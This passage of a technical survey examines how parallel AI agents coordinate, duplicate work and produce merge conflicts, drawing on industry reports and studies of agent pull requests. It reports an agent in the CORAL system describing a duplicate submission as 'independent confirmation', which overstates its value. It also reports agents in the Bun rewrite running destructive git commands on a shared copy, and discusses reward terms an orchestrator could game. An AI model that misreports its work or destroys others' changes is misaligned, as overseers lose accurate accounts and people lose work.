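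The repository was also much less busy. If Carlini's agents ran for the whole two weeks, the 16 agents together started about six sessions per hour. With one or two claims per session, two agents would seldom have pushed a claim within the same few seconds. At Cursor's later rate of 1,000 commits an hour, pushing claims to a single git branch might have caused many rejections.

Cursor's optimistic version resembles Carlini's method, because both reject a write based on an old copy. Yet Cursor's agents avoided hard tasks under the optimistic version, and Carlini doesn't report that problem. His failing tests may explain the difference, since they gave each agent a specific task and a way to tell whether it had succeeded. Cursor's early instructions were vaguer, and Lin writes that agents spent effort on obscure browser features. Carlini also used a different model, Claude Opus 4.6, while Cursor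 moved from Opus 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Isolating the effect of the lock would require running the same agents on the same tasks with both methods.

### Cognition's single-writer rule

Cognition makes the coding agent Devin. Its co-founder Walden Yan argued against parallel agents in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, a June 2025 post. In the post's main example, as repeated in the notes *Cognition / Devin*, an orchestrator has to build a clone of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. One subagent misunderstands its part and builds a background in the style of Super Mario Bros. Another makes a bird that doesn't look like a game asset. The orchestrator then has to combine the mismatched pieces.

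Part of the problem is that the subagents have too little information, so Yan recommends giving them everything the orchestrator has seen and done. In an interview for jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), he explains that this isn't enough because actions often contain "implicit decisions", such as which style to draw in or how other code should call a function. Two agents with identical background information can still make these decisions differently, and neither can see the other's decisions while both are working. This is how the two agents in the booking system chose different date formats.

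Yan proposed running agents in sequence, so the second sees everything the first did. This gives up the speed of parallel work. The history also grows until it no longer fits in the context window, and Cognition trained a separate model to compress it. A commentator on timkellogg.me (2025) objected that adding a compression model already makes the system multi-agent. Yan had no objection to subagents that only read, such as those that search a codebase, though he warned that they can return contradictory reports.

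The Flappy Bird example is an illustration, and Yan doesn't say how often parallel agents failed in practice. His argument applies most strongly to jobs that leave many decisions open. Writing a C compiler leaves fewer decisions open than writing a new game, because the language standard and the tests already determine much of the compiler's behaviour.

On 22 April 2026, Cognition (2026) announced *Multi-Agents: What's Actually Working*, a revision by Yan. In its blog summary, Cognition says a narrower class of systems now works, in which "agents contribute intelligence while writes stay single-threaded". In other words, several agents may investigate, advise or criticise, but only one makes the changes.

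ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026), a case study based on the revised post, describes how Cognition has a second agent review the code Devin writes without seeing Devin's conversation. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs per pull request (a set of changes submitted for merging), and Cognition classes about 58% of these bugs as severe. Devin then compares the findings with the user's instructions to avoid making changes the user didn't ask for.

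This is an exception to Yan's advice to share as much context as possible. Agents that write code need to know each other's decisions, but a reviewer may find more problems if it doesn't know why the author thought the code was correct. The figures don't show how much the separate context helps, because ZenML reports neither a comparison with a reviewer that had seen the whole conversation nor the number of false alarms.

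In another Cognition arrangement, a small, fast model can query a larger one while it writes. This worked poorly with Cognition's own SWE-1.5 model, which often failed to identify when it needed help. Pairing two strong models gave better results.

### How strict is the rule?

Cognition's own product lets several agents write code for the same job. *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026), published a month before Yan's revision, describes a main Devin that divides a large task among other Devins, monitors them and resolves any conflicts. The other Devins work in parallel, each in its own virtual machine, for example to refactor different batches of code. The rule therefore seems to mean one writer for each piece of work rather than one for the whole job, with one agent dividing the job. If so, Cognition's system is close to Cursor's planners and isolated workers.

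*The Age of Async Agents*, Latent Space's 2026 interview with Yan, reports that letting Cognition's Devin agents message each other freely was chaotic. In everyday use, it worked better to have one Devin divide the work and run the others on separate machines, where they had little opportunity to conflict. But Cognition hasn't solved how an isolated subagent can pass on a discovery that should change what the others are doing, which ZenML lists as an open problem.

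Yan also describes experiments in which Cognition built products by merging agents' work automatically, without code review. As of December 2025, this worked for about two weeks. After that, changing a button's colour could mean finding ten separate implementations of the button, some with slightly different colours. In the same interview, Cole Murray, creator of the open-source agent system OpenInspect, describes codebases that end up with about a dozen date-formatting functions. Neither example shows that the agents were working at the same time, so separate sessions that failed to find existing code could explain the duplicates equally well.

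Cognition also had a single Devin rebuild a Windows-like operating system by working for a long time and managing its own context. The interview presents this as an alternative to Cursor's browser project, but the two teams built different things with different systems, so their results don't show whether hundreds of agents would have done either job better than one.

### Keeping 64 agents apart in the Bun rewrite

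Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) is a later and more specific account. Sumner used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model to translate the 535,496 lines of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the Zig programming language to Rust. Anthropic owns Bun, so this report also comes from a company that sells the tools. According to Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, the work took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at public prices.

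Before the agents translated anything, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust. Claude wrote the results in a guide for the other agents. A second file specified how long each piece of data should stay in memory, which Rust requires programmers to make explicit. Separate agents checked both files for contradictions, and Sumner tried the process on three source files before starting on all 1,448. The agents therefore began with written answers to many of the questions that Yan expected them to answer differently from one another.

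They still collided within about two minutes. One agent ran `git stash`, another ran `git stash pop`, and then came a `git reset HEAD --hard`, which discards uncommitted changes. The agents shared one working copy. Garg's four subagents had narrowly avoided the same accident.

Sumner couldn't give each agent its own worktree because the repository was so large that the copies would have filled the disk. The agents' changes would also have to compile together eventually. Instead, he told the agents never to use those two commands, or any git command that didn't commit a specific file. He then split the work among four worktrees, with 16 agents in each, to speed it up.

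Once the agents had translated all the files, the Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors. The harness ran the compiler's check once, grouped the errors by package and file, and saved them as a work list. Agents could not run the check or use git until the end of each round. Sumner organised the 64 agents into 16 loops of four. In each loop, one agent fixed errors, two reviewed the changes, and one applied the reviewers' corrections. The agent that fixed errors and the one that applied corrections took turns, so at most about 16 agents were changing code at any time, or four in each worktree.

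Sumner reports that the work went ahead after these changes, and the agents made 695 commits in the busiest hour. The ban on certain commands, the division by file and the written guide took effect at the same time, so their separate effects can't be determined from his account. The translation was also easier to divide than most programming jobs, since each source file needed a corresponding new file. Bun's existing tests could check the result because they were written in a third language, TypeScript.

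Other developers also let agents share a working copy. In *just talk to it*, on steipete.me, a developer describes trying worktrees several times and abandoning them because working without them was faster. Each agent commits only the files it has edited, much as in Sumner's rule. In *Agent Swarms are a Distributed Systems Problem*, Robert Escriva of the database company Chroma points out that worktrees only postpone conflicts until the merge. The merge still protects against lost updates, but the delay makes incompatible decisions harder to correct because each agent keeps building on its own decisions.

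Sumner's ban was only an instruction, which agents could ignore. When they began running Bun's tests, he decided he needed "stronger isolation than 'please'". Some tests start about 10,000 processes or write gigabytes to disk, which affects every agent on the machine, even those in other worktrees. He had the operating system limit the tests' memory and processor time, but the machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

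## Reports from research systems: repeated searches and too many subagents

Research subagents mostly read, so they seldom overwrite each other's work. Yan exempted such read-only subagents from his objection to multi-agent systems. But they can still repeat each other's searches or miss part of the question, and a system can start more of them than the question needs. These failures are hard to see in the final answer, because two reports on the same articles combine into one longer text without a conflict or a failed test. Developers have found them mainly by reading the agents' logs.

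### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes Claude's Research feature. An orchestrator, which Anthropic calls the lead agent, plans how to investigate the user's question and starts subagents that search in parallel. When they return their findings, the lead agent either starts more subagents or writes the answer.

Early versions started as many as 50 subagents for simple questions. Some agents searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist, and some distracted each other with too many updates. The lead agent's instructions to its subagents were often too short. When it assigned research on the semiconductor shortage, one subagent explored the 2021 shortage of chips for cars while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025.

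Anthropic changed the lead agent's prompt so that each subagent gets an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. These are essentially the four fields in UT Austin's slides.

For example, the lead agent could ask one subagent why carmakers ran short of chips in 2021, tell it to use company filings and trade journals from 2020 to 2022, and request a list of causes with a source for each. The boundary would exclude other industries and later years because other subagents are covering them. The subagent can then stop when a search leads to 2025, and the lead agent can compare the boundaries to find years that no subagent is covering. Some searches will still overlap, since one article about chip factories may cover both periods. The lead agent also needs enough information about the subject to divide it before any subagent reports back.

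To limit the number of subagents, Anthropic put explicit rules in the prompt. Simple fact-finding needs one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls. A direct comparison might need two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research might use more than ten subagents with clearly divided responsibilities. The lead agent still has to judge which kind of question it has, but the rules give it a starting point for deciding how much effort to spend.

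Anthropic's account gives results for the whole system. A Claude Opus 4 lead agent with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research evaluation. Single agents used about four times as many tokens as ordinary chats, and multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many, which is nearly four times as many as a single agent.

Those extra tokens may account for much of the gain. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. A single agent with four times the usual token budget would have been a closer comparison. Anthropic also didn't compare the finished system with its own earlier versions, so neither the 90.2% nor the 15-fold figure isolates the effect of the better instructions or the rules on the number of subagents.

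Even after these changes, the lead agent waited for each group of subagents to finish before it continued, and it couldn't redirect them while they worked. If two of them began researching the same thing, the lead agent would detect the overlap only after both had finished.

### The same change, submitted two minutes apart

*Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) follows a case of duplicated work from one submission to the next. The case occurred in CORAL, another group's system, in which several coding agents try to improve one program. The agents choose their own experiments and share a log of past attempts and a collection of notes. Zhang and colleagues ran CORAL without changing how it searches.

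In this run, four agents had to rewrite libexpat, a library that reads XML files, in assembly language. They used OpenAI's Codex with the GPT-5.5 model, and an automatic evaluator scored each version they submitted. Two of the agents, A and B, submitted these changes:

| Hours into the run | Agent | Change | Score |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 2.72 | A | Reject undeclared name prefixes | 8.42 |
| 2.82 | A | Reject duplicate attributes | 8.74 |
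| 2.85 | B | Reject duplicate attributes | 8.74 |
| 2.99 | A | Check reserved prefixes | 9.79 |
| 3.03 | B | Check reserved prefixes | 9.79 |

After A's first submission, B adopted A's version as its starting point. Both agents then chose to add a check for duplicate attributes. B had read the shared log when its session began, before A submitted its check, and didn't read it again before submitting its own. The two changes were nearly identical and used the same name for a new function.

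Both agents noticed the overlap. A recorded it in the shared notes, and both identified reserved prefixes as the next thing to work on. B then posted a note claiming that task. But A had not listed the notes since B posted the claim, and it went ahead with the same task. Within 13 minutes, the two agents had each written the same two features, and neither of B's versions raised the best score.

The first overlap resembles the case of the two date-formatting functions. The second is more informative because B claimed the work, as a careful colleague would, but the claim failed because nothing required A to read it before starting or submitting. Git required Carlini's agents to fetch any competing claim before pushing their own, but CORAL had no such check.

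B recorded its first duplicate as an independent confirmation. This overstated its value, because the evaluator had already scored A's version and nobody had asked for a second one. CORAL marked both of B's submissions as improvements because it compared each with the version B had started from instead of the best version so far. A count of "improvements" would therefore have hidden the duplication.

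Shared notes did help in another CORAL run, on a compiler for the programming language Lua. One agent read a note that another had written more than two hours earlier and found that the leading version lacked a useful feature. It wrote the feature again, which raised the score from 88.46 to 89.01. Two other agents then restored the same feature without further gain. Zhang and colleagues chose both traces as illustrations, so the traces don't show how often agents in CORAL duplicate work.

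### Assigning experiments to the agents

In Zhang and colleagues' own system, the agents that carry out experiments don't choose them. An agent called the Advisor divides the work, as an orchestrator would, among subagents called Workers. Each round has these steps:

1. The harness starts a new Advisor session with the best program so far and a summary of recent attempts, grouped by the direction they explored.
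2. The Advisor gives each Worker a concrete experiment. It can spread the Workers over different problems or have them try distinct approaches to one problem.
3. Each Worker makes three attempts, by default, in its own workspace. It sees its assignment, its current program, and feedback on its previous attempt, but nothing from the other Workers.
4. An evaluator scores every attempt, and the harness saves the results for the next round.

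The system is "stateless", meaning no agent keeps its conversation between sessions. The harness stores the programs and scores and selects what each new session will see. The summary also separates experiments that ran correctly but didn't improve the score from those that crashed, so the Advisor doesn't abandon a good idea because one Worker implemented it badly.

Zhang and colleagues tested the assignments by saving the system's state partway through a run and continuing from it with and without them. Without assignments, the Advisor still ran, but the harness withheld its proposals and told each Worker to run an independent trial. The researchers ran three continuations of each kind from each saved state, and each continuation used another 100 million tokens. The two tasks were the libexpat rewrite and making a small program finish in fewer processor cycles.

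| Task and starting point | Average progress with assignments | Average progress without |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Processor cycles, after 100M tokens | 25.7 cycles saved | 23.0 cycles saved |
| Processor cycles, after 200M tokens | 27.0 cycles saved | 14.7 cycles saved |
| libexpat, after 70M tokens | 2.66 points gained | 0.42 points gained |
| libexpat, after 140M tokens | 2.44 points gained | 1.16 points gained |

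The libexpat differences are large compared with the variation between runs, but the difference in the first row is not, and three runs are too few to show whether it is real.

Logs from one libexpat run without assignments show a round in which the Advisor proposed three different tasks, but all three Workers instead wrote code to decode special characters in text. None of them improved the score. Later in that run, two Workers submitted files that were identical except for one label. In each of the other two runs without assignments, all three Workers also chose the same feature at least once. The Workers, all copies of one model with the same starting code, seem to have preferred the same tasks.

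The experiment doesn't show that less duplication caused all of the extra progress. An assignment keeps two Workers on different tasks, but it also contains an idea from an agent that has seen the results of every direction, which might help even a lone Worker. Zhang and colleagues didn't test a version that gave each Worker a different task at random, which would separate the two effects.

They tested whether Workers would do better with more information. In another version, each Worker received its assignment and could also read the full record of experiments and the other Workers' current programs. Progress on the processor-cycle task was 43% lower from the earlier starting point and 17% lower from the later one. One full run with this access ended at 1,336 cycles, compared with an average of 1,112 for the normal system. The extra information evidently didn't help these Workers, perhaps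 because they had to read so much of it.

Coordination by the Advisor accounted for at most 0.51% of the tokens and 2.3% of the money spent on models in the runs that Zhang and colleagues analysed. In SwarmResearch, a competing system, the coordinator used 8% to 11% of the tokens, partly because it kept one long conversation going and had to process it again at every call. The comparison favours the Advisor's stateless design, but all of the tasks had an automatic evaluator. An Advisor for a research report would have no score to use in judging which direction was working.

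### What an audit of failed runs counts as repetition

Cemri and Pan (2025) examined a much larger sample of 1,642 traces, or full records of single runs, from seven multi-agent systems. Human annotators developed a taxonomy of 14 kinds of failure from a smaller set of traces, and a language model then used it to label the rest. The systems ran on models from the GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama families, which date from 2023 to early 2025, so the failure rates may not hold for current models.

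"Step repetition" was the most common kind of failure Cemri and Pan labelled, at 15.7% of the total. It means that a system needlessly repeats steps it has already completed. The category is not limited to duplicated work among parallel subagents, because it also includes a single agent running the same search twice. In several of the sampled systems, such as ChatDev and MetaGPT, agents with different job titles take turns, so they have little opportunity to do the same work at the same time. Cemri and Pan therefore class step repetition as a problem of system design rather than misalignment between agents.

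Misalignment between agents accounts for another 32.3% of failures. The largest part of this category, 13.2% of all failures, consists of agents whose actions don't match their own reasoning, which can also happen to an agent working alone. Agents that ignored another agent's input make up 1.9%, and agents that withheld information make up less than 1%. The 36.9% that Yang and colleagues cited for their argument about concurrency matches an earlier version of this audit. Neither the 32.3% nor the 36.9% can be used to estimate how often parallel agents conflict.

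Repetition is also a poor predictor of failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same taxonomy to agents running on newer models. Agents using Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones. Some of this repetition may be a normal part of exploring a problem, such as reopening a file to check a detail.

### Training an orchestrator to delegate

Anthropic put its rules on the number of subagents in a prompt, while Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, trained a model to choose the number itself. Moonshot's technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes an orchestrator trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and becomes more likely to repeat behaviour that earned high rewards. The subagents ran on fixed earlier versions of the model and were not trained with the orchestrator, because a wrong final answer isn't enough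 to tell whether the orchestrator divided the job badly or a subagent did its part badly.

Training can go wrong in two opposite ways. An orchestrator may do everything itself and never discover that delegation would help, which the Kimi team calls serial collapse. Or, if training rewards it for starting subagents, it may start many of them without dividing the task in any meaningful way. The team calls this spurious parallelism, and it is a form of excess spawning. The reward has three terms:

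r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The term r_parallel rewards starting subagents, to prevent serial collapse. The term r_finish rewards the share of subagents that complete their subtasks, to discourage spurious parallelism. The term r_perf measures the quality of the final result. The weights on the first two terms, λ₁ and λ₂, shrink to zero during training, so by the end the orchestrator gains nothing from delegating unless doing so improves the result or saves time.

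The team measures time in "critical steps". A run consists of stages, and in each stage the orchestrator either uses a tool or starts a group of subagents. A stage takes as long as the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent:

critical steps = sum over all stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest subagent)

Suppose that each of twelve documents takes one step to read, and that the orchestrator needs one step to delegate the reading. If one subagent reads them all, the stage counts as 13 critical steps. If four subagents read three documents each, it counts as 4. If one of the four reads nine documents and the others read one each, it counts as 10. Limiting the number of critical steps during training therefore encourages the orchestrator to divide work evenly.

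The limit does less to prevent pointless subagents. In the earlier example of a question about a library version, six subagents that take five steps each count as 6 critical steps, the same as one subagent would, so the five unnecessary ones are not penalised. The finish rate has a similar gap, since a subagent can easily complete a trivial or duplicate task. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, describes the critical-steps measure as penalising pseudo-parallelism, but under the published formula it does so only when the extra subagents make a stage longer. A penalty on total tokens would address the waste more directly.

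During training, accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose. The finished system scored 78.4% on BrowseComp, compared with 60.6% for the same model as a single agent. But a single agent that managed its context window, for example by discarding old material when it filled up, scored 74.9%. Much of the gain may therefore come from keeping the context window clear, which doesn't require parallel agents. The time savings are more clearly due to parallel work. On WideSearch, a benchmark that requires collecting many facts, the system reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent.

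These results compare complete systems, so they don't show how much r_finish reduced spurious parallelism. According to the survey, Moonshot's public material also leaves out too much of the training recipe for others to reproduce it.

Other measurements of parallel work can also give higher scores to wasteful runs. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of models as orchestrators, reports the average number of subagents running at once and a "parallelism gain", which is the time a run would have taken if its parts had run in sequence, divided by the time it actually took. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once, but Gemini 3 Flash achieved the highest gain with a moderate number. Even a high gain is little evidence that the subagents were useful. If six subagents each search for one minute and five of them search in the wrong place, the gain is about six, even though one subagent searching in the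 right place would have finished just as soon.

### When extra agents stop helping

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, compared single agents with four kinds of multi-agent system. They tested 260 configurations on six benchmarks and kept the prompts, tools and computing budgets the same. This avoids a problem with Anthropic's comparison, in which the multi-agent system could use more tokens.

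A single agent's performance on the task was the best predictor of whether extra agents would help. Above a certain level of performance, adding agents was unlikely to improve the result. In 94% of further tests on two coding benchmarks, this threshold correctly predicted whether coordination would help. A plausible reason is that a capable agent leaves few errors for others to correct, while dividing the work and combining the results still takes effort.

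Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical rule, not a universal law. Their full statistical model identified the best arrangement in 87% of held-out cases but explained only about 37% of the variation in performance, so it is better for choosing between arrangements than for predicting how much a user will gain.

Whether coordination helps also depends on the structure of the task. Kim and Liu (2026) report in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* that, in an earlier analysis of 180 configurations, coordination greatly improved performance on tasks whose parts could run in parallel but reduced it on tasks in which each step depended on the last.

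Zhang and colleagues varied the number of Workers while keeping the total token budget the same. They used the processor-cycle task, where fewer cycles are better, and four programming tasks, where a higher score is better.

| Workers | Processor cycles | Dart | Git | libexpat | Lua | Average hours, programming tasks |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 1 | 1,109 | 14.8 | 25.7 | 27.1 | 97.3 | 62.1 |
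| 3 | 1,112 | 45.2 | 28.8 | 31.3 | 96.2 | 22.6 |
| 7 | 1,113 | 18.1 | 29.0 | 34.5 | 96.2 | 14.4 |
| 15 | 1,107 | 38.1 | 24.8 | 31.9 | 89.6 | 8.5 |

More Workers always saved time, but no number was best for every task. The Lua results fit the threshold that Kim and colleagues found, because one Worker already scored 97.3 and adding more only lowered the score. On Dart, where one Worker did poorly, all the larger groups did better. But most of the results come from a single run, and the Dart scores rise, fall and rise again as Workers are added, which suggests that chance had a large influence.

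Fifteen Workers were never the best choice on the four programming tasks. Duplication is one possible reason, but with a fixed budget, each of 15 Workers also gets only a fifth of the tokens that each of three would get, so it has fewer attempts to develop an idea. The length of the test matters for the same reason. On the processor-cycle task, seven Workers were 337 cycles behind one Worker after a quarter of the token budget, but only four behind by the end.

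## Evidence from public repositories: merge conflicts and clean merges that fail

Carlini, Lin and Sumner each described one project, so their reports can't show how common conflicts are. Researchers can use public repositories to count conflicts across many projects. A coding agent often submits its work as a pull request, which a project's maintainers can merge or reject. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, list traces that identify agents' work, including branch names that begin with `codex/` and commits that name Claude as a co-author. They warn that the data are partial, and some agents have settings that control how commits mention them.

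These traces usually identify the product that wrote a change, but not who started the agent or why. Two Codex pull requests may come from two subagents of one orchestrator, from one user on different days, or from two people who have never been in contact. No study described here distinguishes between these cases.

### Conflicts with the main branch

In *AGENTICFLICT*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) tested whether agents' pull requests would merge into their target branches. They began with AIDev, a collection of 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents, and kept the 142,652 that were still open or had closed without merging. For each one, they ran a trial merge of the agent's latest commit into the target branch. For closed pull requests, they used the target branch as it stood at closing.

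The trial merge could be run for 107,026 pull requests. The others mostly came from deleted repositories or depended on commits that no longer existed. Git reported a textual conflict in 29,609 of these merges, or 27.67%. Half of the conflicting pull requests had conflicts in at most two files, but a few were so large that the average was 540 conflicting lines.

The conflict rate rose with the size of the change, from about 10% for pull requests that changed around two lines to almost 30% for those that changed around 25. It levelled off at 32% to 33% for medium-sized changes and fell slightly for the largest.

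The sample excludes merged pull requests because Git doesn't record conflicts resolved before the merge. Excluding them makes the agents hard to compare, since maintainers merge some agents' work much more often than others'. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, measured merge rates in AIDev-pop, a subset of 33,596 pull requests from more popular repositories.

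| Agent | Unmerged pull requests tested | Share of these with a conflict | Share of all pull requests merged, in AIDev-pop |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Copilot | 16,954 | 15.2% | 43.0% |
| Cursor | 7,196 | 19.7% | 65.2% |
| Devin | 8,241 | 22.8% | 53.8% |
| Claude Code | 779 | 25.9% | 59.0% |
| OpenAI Codex | 73,856 | 31.8% | 82.6% |

Codex's conflict rate among tested pull requests is twice Copilot's, but those pull requests are a much smaller and more unusual part of Codex's work than of Copilot's. If no merged pull request had had a conflict and the merge rates in AIDev-pop applied to the whole collection, conflicts would affect about 5.5% of all Codex pull requests and 8.7% of Copilot's, reversing the order. Both assumptions are doubtful, but the calculation shows how much the ranking depends on the excluded cases.

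The 27.67% includes conflicts with anything that people or agents added to the target branch after the pull request began, so it also doesn't measure how often agents conflict with each other.

### Conflicts between two open pull requests

In *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026) merged agents' pull requests with each other. They used the AIDev-pop dataset, which covers December 2024 to July 2025, so the agents are much older than the one that rewrote Bun. In this dataset, 79.4% of the pull requests were open at the same time as another agent pull request in the same repository.

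Ten repositories accounted for 91.4% of all such pairs. To keep them from dominating the result, Xu and colleagues took only one pair from each repository for each of two groups. The first group had 625 pairs in which both pull requests came from the same product, such as Codex, and the second had 122 pairs in which they came from different products. The researchers then ran a trial merge of the two branches in each pair and got a result for 716 of the 747.

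Textual conflicts occurred in 119 of 601 pairs from the same product (19.8%) and 48 of 115 pairs from different products (41.7%). Most of the conflicting files were source code. In 27% of the conflicts that git reported, one agent had changed a file that the other had deleted or moved. In another 15%, both agents had created a file with the same name but different contents, which may mean they were working on the same thing.

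*Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, weakens the case that agents from different companies work together badly. It compared pairs of agents from different products with pairs from the same product in the same 60 repositories. Different-product pairs conflicted in 26 repositories and same-product pairs in 17, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.078). The same-product rate in these repositories was 28.3%, compared with 19.8% in the full sample, so projects that use several agents may have more conflicts of every kind.

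Two pull requests can also be open at the same time even if the agents that opened them never worked at the same time. The first may wait for weeks while the project changes, so the second agent may start from a much newer version.

### Conflicts in files that only one agent changed

The later paper introduces MergeGym, a benchmark for coordinating pull requests, and examines 715 of the replayed pairs for which lists of changed files were available. In 79 of the 167 conflicts, or 47.3%, the two lists had no file in common. This seems impossible if git reports a conflict only when both branches change the same part of a file. An invented example shows how it happens:

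1. On Monday, `prices.py` contains the line `tax = 0.19`. Agent A starts from this version and changes the line to `tax = 0.20`.
2. On Tuesday, a maintainer changes the same line on the main branch to `tax = 0.21`.
3. On Wednesday, agent B starts from the new main branch and edits only `report.py`.

A's pull request lists `prices.py` and B's lists `report.py`, because each list covers only the changes since that agent's own starting point. But when git merges the two branches, it compares both with their latest common version, the one from Monday. B's branch includes the maintainer's new tax rate, which Monday's version lacks, so git reports a conflict in `prices.py` even though B never edited that file.

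The data fit this explanation. In 64 of the 79 cases, every conflicting file was on exactly one of the two lists. Subramanian and colleagues then tried to apply both agents' changes to the common version, as if the agents had started together. They managed this for 48 pairs, all of which merged cleanly. The other 31 attempts failed, often because a change no longer applied, so they provide no evidence either way. The researchers lacked the records to check whether each pull request already conflicted with the main branch.

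These 167 conflicts also produced the rates of 19.8% and 41.7%. At least 48 of them would not have occurred if both agents had started from the same commit, as subagents of one orchestrator often do. Giving each subagent separate files should therefore prevent nearly all textual conflicts when the subagents start together. This works less well if the orchestrator starts another subagent later from a newer version.

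### Predicting which changes will conflict

Subramanian and colleagues tested how well simple signals predict a textual conflict in 497 pairs from repositories they had not used to fit their models. They measured each signal by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen conflicting pair above a randomly chosen clean one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Signal | AUROC |
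| :- | :- |
| The two pull requests list a common file | 0.694 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5's estimate from the two file lists | 0.732 |
| The two branches have changed a common file since their latest common version | 0.877 |
| Logistic regression with 12 features | 0.882 |
| Random forest with the same 12 features | 0.902 |

The third signal is almost as good as the logistic regression because it includes changes that a branch inherited from the main branch. Across the whole set, Claude Haiku, which was given only the file lists, identified 2 of the 79 conflicts without a common file.

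With either of the last two models, checking the riskiest third of the pairs would find more than 80% of the conflicts. But once the changes exist, there is little reason to predict textual conflicts, since a trial merge takes a median of 0.02 seconds. At that speed, an orchestrator could check all 190 pairs of branches from 20 subagents in about four seconds. Subramanian and colleagues recommend checking every pair when the check is this fast and using prediction only for slower checks, such as building and testing the merged program.

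A prediction made before the work starts would help an orchestrator more, but it is harder to make. A language model given only what was known when two pull requests opened, such as their titles and descriptions, predicted with an AUROC of 0.704 whether they would share a file. Adding other information available at that time raised this to 0.740. The descriptions were written when the work was largely done, so an orchestrator that has only a plan may predict less accurately.

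Sharing a file doesn't necessarily cause a conflict. In a separate set of 5,936 pairs that shared at least one source file and had both eventually merged, 21.1% conflicted. The rate rose from 5% for pairs sharing one source file to 24% for those sharing six or more.

The researchers also simulated delaying some pull requests in 97 repositories. Handling one pull request at a time removed every file overlap but made the median project take 167% longer. Delaying only the pull requests that a model expected to overlap removed a median of 92% of overlaps and added 65% to the time. Perfect knowledge of future overlaps would have reduced the added time to 33%. The simulation assumes that agents would have done the same work in the same time after a delay, and it measures shared files, not conflicts.

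Resolving a conflict can lose work. In a pilot with 162 conflicts, Subramanian and colleagues compared each conflicting passage with the version the project eventually kept. In 49.6% of the passages they could locate, that version exactly matched the later pull request. Sometimes the later version may have included the earlier change, but in other cases the earlier change was probably lost, as in Carlini's kernel stage. *A Characterization Study of Merge Conflicts in Java Projects* (Shen, Gulzar and colleagues, 2023) found that human developers had also kept only one branch's changes in 206 of 320 genuine textual conflicts.

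### Duplicated pull requests

A trial merge is a poor test for duplicated work. Subramanian and colleagues found 6,945 pairs of pull requests with nearly identical titles, and 79.6% had no file in common. Some pairs may cover different tasks under a generic title, but two agents can also solve the same problem in different files.

Maintainers' decisions provide better evidence. Ehsani and colleagues read 600 rejected agent pull requests and classified 142 (23%) as duplicates because a maintainer had referred to another pull request with the same change. In *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026) found that 72 of 326 bug fixes closed without merging (22.1%) addressed a problem that another pull request had already solved. The share was 32% for Copilot and 9% for Codex.

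These shares apply only to rejected work. Alam and colleagues drew their sample from the 2,113 fixes that were closed, out of 8,106 in total, so about 6% of all the agents' fixes were probably redundant in this sense. The other solution may have come from a person. Some of the "duplicates" were not wasted, either. In one of Ehsani and colleagues' examples, a maintainer closed a pull request because a new one combined its changes with others.

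Many duplicates are impossible to count. Ehsani and colleagues classified 38% of their sample as abandoned without meaningful human review, and *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) reports that 67.9% of the rejected pull requests in another sample had no clear explanation. Some of these may have been duplicates that nobody labelled. If a user runs two agents on one bug and submits only the better fix, or an orchestrator discards one of two identical results, the repository contains no trace of the discarded attempt. These counts also exclude duplicates that maintainers merged, such as two functions that format dates.

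### Clean merges that fail in human projects

Brun, Holmes and colleagues (2013), in *Early Detection of Collaboration Conflicts and Risks*, replayed merges from nine open-source projects and found that 16% of the merges had textual conflicts. They also built and tested the merged versions for three projects with usable tests. About 1% of merges combined cleanly but failed to build, and another 6% built but failed a test. Git therefore did not detect one in three of the conflicts in these projects.

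The share of merges with test failures ranged from 3% in one project to 28% in another, so the average depends heavily on which projects the researchers chose. Another difficulty is that a test that fails after a merge may already have been failing before it, as *Using Information Flow to estimate interference between developers same method contributions* (2024) points out.

Shen and colleagues examined 117,218 merges from 208 Java projects, running the merged version's tests only if both branches passed their own. They found 15,886 merges with textual conflicts, 79 that failed to build and only 33 that failed a test. A rate of 33 in 117,218 far understates how often merges fail tests, because many merges never reached the testing step. But the small number shows how hard it is to find confirmed semantic conflicts in a project's history.

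### STALE: testing the same patches alone and together

In *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, Xia, Wu and Park (2026) used a benchmark called STALE to study semantic conflicts between agents. Their example is a service that stores prices in a database. Agent A speeds up the service by making it cache each price it reads, and changes the existing update function to remove the old price from the cache. Meanwhile, agent B adds a function that updates many prices at once and writes them directly to the database.

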